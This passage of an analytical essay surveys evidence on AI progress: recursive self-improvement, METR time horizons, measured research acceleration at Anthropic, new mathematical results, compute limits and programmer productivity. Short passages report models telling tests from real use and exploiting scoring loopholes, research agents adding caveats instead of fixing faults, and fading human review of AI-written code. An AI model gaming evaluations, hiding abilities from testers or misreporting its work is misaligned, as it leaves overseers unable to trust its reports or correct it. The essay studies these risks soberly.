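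Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They also announce a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between capability and its effects.

### Rapid transformation and the research loop

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses its AI first to write code, then to do research, and by the end of 2027 has systems that far surpass people. Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised those dates since, but the reasoning is the same:

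1. AI research happens largely on computers, and AI companies can hand it to AI as soon as AI is good enough.
2. Faster research produces better AI, which then does research faster still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
3. Nothing stops the process near human ability, so it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
4. A superintelligence can get round whatever slows its own spread, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

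In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the loop to begin within two to ten years.

AI is already improving quickly without a full loop. Genewein and colleagues identify three trends behind this. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go about three times as far. Multiplied together, these trends increase "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a factor of 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, or a thousandfold in three years. It is less certain how much capability this adds. If each further gain in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth yields only steady progress.

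Growth at a constant rate is exponential. AI that does AI research could raise the rate itself, and when a quantity's growth rate rises with the quantity, its growth is hyperbolic. Mathematically, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date, but in practice some resource runs short long before then and the curve bends into an S. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows where the curve will bend for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

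A toy calculation shows why the pace of AI progress is so hard to predict. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes 12 months. The improved AI then works twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more work because the easy ideas are gone. Progress speeds up if that doubling takes less than twice as much work as the first, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

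| Work each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Length of the second doubling | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 33 years |

In the first row, all the doublings after the tenth would happen within about six more months, no matter how many there were, which is why people talk about a "singularity". The three cases look similar for the first year or two, and estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find are too rough for us to know which case is right.

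The calculation also leaves out everything that research needs besides researchers. Three shortages could throttle the loop:

- **Computing power:** Automated researchers run on the same chips as their experiments and the company's paying customers. A company can copy a researcher in seconds, but it can't copy a data centre.
- **Experiments:** Some ideas only prove themselves in a large training run, which takes weeks or months however many other ideas are waiting.
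- **Real-world data:** AI can practise chess or coding without leaving the computer. To learn whether a drug works, it needs patients and time.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe the effect of such bottlenecks with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then the whole job speeds up by:

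1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If it does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, the job goes about nine times as fast, and at 99 per cent about fifty times. The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore have a large effect on the overall speed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on AI research, takes the middle position that AI self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a sudden takeoff.

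Each of these shortages could ease, however. AI with better research judgement would waste fewer experiments, so it could get more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by letting AI learn from its own attempts at tasks, both in simulations and in the real world. The AI Futures Project adds that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and that an AI that learned faster could learn a lot from them.

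Experiments can test whether AI has research judgement, and Narayanan, Kapoor and a large team ran one in 2026. They took two unpublished AI papers, gave leading AI agents the central question of each, and allowed them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The team calls this method a "shadow evaluation", and the abstract of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* presents it as a way to test research that has no simple right answer.

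Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Better software around the same models might also have fixed some of the faults, such as the unspent budget. But the result fits a pattern in which AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart perhaps from a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as some mathematical puzzles. Mathematics, where proofs can be checked, seems to be a bigger exception than that, based on the results that Genewein and colleagues list.

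Some AI research can be checked automatically. For example, a program can measure within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster. Other parts, such as deciding which question deserves six months of effort, depend on taste. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid gains on the checkable part but doubt that these will add up to an explosion. Nobody knows how far a company could get on the checkable part alone, and this is perhaps the most important unknown about the loop.

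The third premise, that progress continues far beyond human ability, faces a different objection. Narayanan argues that many tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos makes it impossible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, however clever the forecaster. He and Kapoor think that predicting political events is already close to such a limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that limits exist but sees no reason why they should lie at the level of today's best people. In the 1980s, a sceptic might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" later did. This seems right as far as it goes, but some limits do lie near human performance, and the only way to find out which is to try.

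The fourth premise is the weakest. Medical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and a drug that an AI designs in an afternoon would still have to go through them. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which distinguishes faster model improvement from faster change in society, also predicts that many such barriers will withstand better AI for longer than people assume.

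But several of the gravest dangers don't depend on the fourth premise. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses AI to develop AI, warns that systems able to build their successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. This could happen inside a single company, before any customer had used the system. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic also wrote that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

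### The cruxes

Most of the disagreement comes down to three questions.

| Question | Critics of hype | Normal technology | Rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are current methods enough? | No. Language models lack understanding or sound reasoning | Enough to transform the economy eventually, but not to replace researchers soon | Probably, and AI can help to find what is missing |
| How fast does capability diffuse? | Slower than sellers claim, though companies push AI where it doesn't belong | Over decades, at the speed of people and institutions | Fast where it counts: AI companies, governments and armed forces |
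| Does automated research compound? | No. This is another promise that sustains investment | Only partly, because of bottlenecks | Yes, enough to overwhelm the other two questions |

Among the hype critics, Marcus has been the most specific about what would prove him wrong. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI now does the last of these on a large scale, at least for its own proofs. Bender and Hanna's case is harder to test this way, because no exam result could refute a claim about whose interests AI serves.

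Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their 2025 guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. In August 2026 they described such a case, writing that people should expect dramatic returns if the bottlenecks to fully automated research prove easy to remove. They also plan to track when AI agents become good enough to transform particular fields, because that will be the real test of their claims about human and institutional barriers.

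Kokotajlo and colleagues publish dates for their predictions, so the predictions can be checked as time passes, and they have changed the dates as evidence came in. They also accept that conformity could make AI research stagnate, and that the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor favour might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly weak. By their own reasoning, the strongest evidence against their view would be that AI was doing nearly all the work in the leading companies while progress continued at its old pace.

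The two teams have cooperated despite their disagreement, and later wrote a joint essay on what they agree about. They disagree most about whether automated research compounds, which is also the hardest question for outsiders to investigate. Anyone can survey how workers use chatbots, but the evidence on compounding is held by a few companies, which mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

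## Are AI capabilities levelling off or still growing?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people concluded that AI was reaching its limits. They had expected a leap, but METR's tests found a modest gain. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. In the replies, one reader doubted that any model would manage tasks eight times as long, at the same success rate, by the end of the year. Another pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a popular coding test by the end of August, when the best score was about 75 per cent.

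These were fair points against *AI 2027*, but they weren't evidence of a plateau. GPT-5 was an average release that people judged against very high expectations. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. GPT-5 came out less than four months later, and the increase in horizon between the two implies a doubling time of about six and a half months, close to the trend METR had found for the years since 2019.

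Growth then sped up. By the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that within weeks her forecasts looked much too cautious. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon 15 months earlier.

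### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores, such as 75 per cent on a coding test, say little about what an AI system can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
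2. It gives an AI agent each task six times and checks whether the agent succeeded or cheated.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the 50 per cent time horizon.

The curve can be written as:

p(T) = 1 / [1 + (T/h)^k]

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of T at which p is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which gives a k of about 0.8. With these values, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 94 per cent of five-minute tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour ones. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a two-hour horizon still fails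 some short tasks and completes some long ones.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work unattended, as people often assume. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A 50 per cent horizon describes success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on each task varies. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

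The people that METR times are also new to the task. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a full week of an experienced employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

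### How fast the horizon is growing

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, it follows the formula:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

The starting horizon is h0, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. Small differences in d matter a great deal after two years, as these projections from a 40-hour horizon show:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | Horizon after 24 months |
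|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11-fold | About 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 64 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100-fold | About two working years |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its chart also showed a scenario in which growth slowed to the seven-month rate by the end of 2026. That slowdown has not appeared, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

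There are good reasons not to treat the table as a forecast. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, and it saw no sign of slowing that would justify fitting an S-curve. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. The trend shows that AI had not reached a plateau by November 2026, but it can't rule out a later one.

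The size of the growth is also less certain than the doubling times suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger one. The 180-fold rise between March 2024 and February 2026 includes a 7.5-fold rise from 4 minutes to half an hour, most of which took little improvement. The remaining 24-fold rise, from half an hour to 12 hours, is still very fast.

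In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, so "about a working week" is a rough figure.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a chart). Lewis thinks a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, because a small rise in score may mean a large gain in usefulness or almost none. If so, no chart can settle whether AI is accelerating. This is a strong argument against reading much into the exact shape of a curve, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is still improving, which only requires new models to keep doing things that older ones couldn't.

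### Is progress speeding up?

The public can only test models that companies have released. To look beyond those models, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, its use of computing power and its unreleased models' benchmark scores, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

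METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers:

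| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A value of 1 would mean progress had continued at its old pace, and a value near 0 would mean a plateau. Even the lowest estimate is above 1, so these data are strong evidence against levelling off. They are weaker evidence about how much progress has accelerated. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

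Part of the acceleration could also be a single jump. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in 2026, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that view hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If so, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

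METR guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the cause of the acceleration, which is the most important question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic changed the verdict.

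If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the effect from the published findings:

1. Capability depends on computing power and on better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
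2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so the work must rise by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times as much effective work.

The first step is consistent with independent figures. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that the gains from better algorithms may be as high as sixfold. At those rates, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast. The second step is much less certain, because nobody has measured whether work and computing power matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra takes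 as some support for the estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. An early METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that people using a newer Claude model did one research task 1.8 times as fast as people using an older one.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI companies will fully automate their research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then feed on itself. A doubling of pace without a matching rise in computing power rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would block any speed-up. A shortage could still slow progress later, as faster researchers compete for the same chips, and Davidson thinks this was always the more plausible version. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic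 redacted that analysis too.

METR's findings cover one company over about one year, and mostly tasks with clear answers, but they are the best evidence yet on whether automated research compounds. Cotra thinks the pace METR found already meets the threshold for accelerated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

### New results in mathematics and computer science

Open problems in mathematics are a useful test of whether AI is still improving, because they have no known solutions for a model to memorise. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

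The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a striking example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver gets a list of yes-or-no variables and a set of conditions, each involving up to three variables, and must decide whether any combination of answers meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so 100 variables give about 10^30. Cleverer methods need fewer steps than checking every combination, but most computer scientists believed the number must still grow exponentially, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

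In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Their methods solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent becomes a shrinking fraction of n as the puzzle grows. OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's method without human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The result doesn't make large 3-SAT puzzles easy in practice, but it undermines many proofs that other problems are hard, because those proofs assumed the hypothesis.

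The same month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it made published progress on about 9 per cent of them. Anyone who looks only at those successes will overestimate how reliable the model is on a given problem, but 372 is far too many to attribute to a few lucky guesses.

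Genewein and colleagues list further results, including a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up problems without special structure. These results make it very hard to argue that AI reached a general plateau in 2025.

### Does the progress carry over to work that is hard to check?

These results come from fields where a computer can check the answer, which is where AI does best. Critics object that AI may be improving quickly in those fields but much more slowly at work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to show.

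METR's November update offers some support for this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index.

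Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work improved at the benchmark's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, which would mean the lag is longer and growing.

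Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that critics are confusing being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd thinks AI is about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check but is catching up quickly, even if research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing improve more slowly than average. His reasons are that being checkable is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on vaguer tasks, only more slowly, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly transfer to others.

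The distinction between AI's level of ability and its rate of improvement is right, and it weakens much of the evidence for the objection. Epoch's and METR's tests of judgement each give a single result from late 2026, which can't show whether AI is improving. Naam's comparison is better evidence because it measures change, but it covers only four months at one company. METR has found exponential growth in several fields besides software, starting from very different levels, but good benchmarks tend to be built in fields where answers are fairly easy to check. Todd's two-year lag is therefore plausible for some kinds of work but unproven for the kinds that matter most to research, such as choosing which problem to work on.

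Mathematics suggests that the line between checkable and uncheckable work isn't sharp. A computer can verify a finished proof, but that check doesn't show which of many possible approaches to try, and the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had to find a good one. However, people had already stated the hypothesis precisely and agreed that it was important, and much of the judgement in research goes into those steps.

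The objection is less reassuring for safety planners than it sounds, because several dangerous abilities are easy to check. For example, an attacker knows at once whether a program has broken into a computer. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. These flaws would let someone who already has access to a machine gain more control over it. An AI system could become extremely good at finding such flaws even if it remained poor at judging philosophy.

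AI's abilities are therefore very uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So people can honestly disagree about whether AI has advanced dramatically or barely at all, depending on whether they test it on mathematics or on its weak points.

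### Why old tests suggest a plateau

Scores on an AI benchmark can level off because the test has a ceiling, even while models keep improving. If 10 per cent of a test's questions have faulty answer keys, for example, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 90 per cent, and scores will flatten as models approach that level. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate like this within two years of release.

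*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which models fix real faults in software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a plateau on this benchmark is now weak evidence about whether capabilities are levelling off.

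Newer tests are designed to be harder and closer to real work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which the coding company Cognition launched in October, grades whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI-written change. A change can pass every automatic test and still fail, for example because it is messy or will be hard to maintain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score leaves plenty of room for improvement, but suggests that AI can already do about half of this work to a professional's satisfaction.

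Models have also become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in scoring. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cheating before it publishes a horizon. Exploiting loopholes makes a model look more capable than it is, while a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could hide a dangerous ability. Testers now have to keep replacing their tests, which makes it harder to compare models over time and tell whether AI is levelling off.

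### Computing power and its limits

AI has improved steadily partly because companies keep using more computing power, and the supply is still growing. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but each year still adds far more computing power than the last.

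Electricity is one limit on growth. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). If the biggest site's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.5 times as efficient each year, the biggest site in 2030 would need more than 7,000 megawatts, or about seven reactors. Companies can spread the load across several sites, but they still need power stations, grid connections and permits, which usually take years to get.

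Chips are another limit, since new factories also take years to build and AI companies have to compete for the chips existing ones make. Data is a third limit. Bengio and colleagues name shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a slowdown before 2030. Training models on their own attempts at tasks eases the data shortage most in fields where a computer can check the attempts, which could make AI's abilities even more uneven.

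Money may run short before any of these. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues report, it would rise from $500 billion to about $49 trillion a year in five years, well above the output of the American economy. So spending growth has to slow within a few years, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

Slower spending wouldn't by itself stop progress. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, down from about 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over 60 per cent of the old pace. Growth could be slower than this, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Davidson also suggests that some improvements may only show up in larger training runs, in which case algorithmic progress would slow along with spending.

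Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if the strongest systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few companies can now afford to use at scale would become affordable for small firms, criminals and eventually almost anyone.

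## How much of that capability reaches workplaces and the economy?

AI's effects at work have been smaller than its progress on tests, and harder to measure. One explanation is that the tools work but, as is normal with new technology, people and organisations need time to adapt to them, perhaps decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Another is that the tools do less than sellers and users believe.

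If slow diffusion is holding AI back, gains should grow as people get more practice and be larger where there are fewer old systems and habits to work around. If people are overstating what AI does, gains should shrink when measured carefully and fade once the novelty wears off. Many of the most quoted findings fit both explanations.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

Programmers are the easiest workers to study because they took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) that they had worked on for five years on average.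 For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Screen recordings showed programmers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well so, as Becker and colleagues stress, it may not apply to beginners or to small new projects. Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the slowdown, because the programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the main tool. In early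 2025, at least, people were badly overestimating how much AI helped them.

That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

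METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks AI helps most were missing from the trial. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

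Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three. The average saving is 27.5 per cent, but if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure only 5 per cent. Finding people willing to be in the comparison group also gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

Surveys avoid this problem but reintroduce the earlier one, that people misjudge their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard, and these add less value than you would expect from the time they would have taken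 without AI.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR was able to check public work by two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

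### From more code to more software

Company records show smaller but more solid gains than the surveys do. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, for *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers have accepted. They estimated how many changes early adopters of the new AI agents would have merged without them, based on the records of colleagues who did not use the agents. The adopters merged 24 per cent more than this estimate, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent.

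The gain lasted all four months of the study. This is evidence against a novelty effect, especially since an earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Engineers were also much more likely to try an agent if many of the people around them already used one, as one would expect of a useful tool spreading by example. However, Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random, and it sells AI tools.

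In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The announcement itself changed little. Programmers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The firm had nearly reached its target by the tenth month, though He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

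This is some of the best evidence for normal diffusion. Gains grew with practice and were concentrated in newer parts of the firm's software, with almost none in the oldest parts. The firm also had unlimited use of the tools and managers who were keen on them, so other firms will probably see smaller gains.

The gains left each reviewer at the firm with about twice as many changes to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm had to undo changes at about the same rate as before, so quality may not have suffered. But safety planners who count on people to check AI's work should note how quickly human review declined, even at a company where everything was going well.

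*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces programmers' output through to finished software. It compares more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI with similar programmers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of its level without AI |
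|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. How much more code helps depends on how easily it can substitute for people's work at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight, and X is the amount of code relative to before while human effort stays the same, output becomes:

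Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are a simplification, but they show how severe the bottleneck is. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. If AI also takes over reviewing, testing and release, the bottleneck moves or disappears, so this estimate applies only to present ways of working.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, which would fit overstatement, or users haven't found the good ones yet, which would fit diffusion. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where some of the benefit may be.

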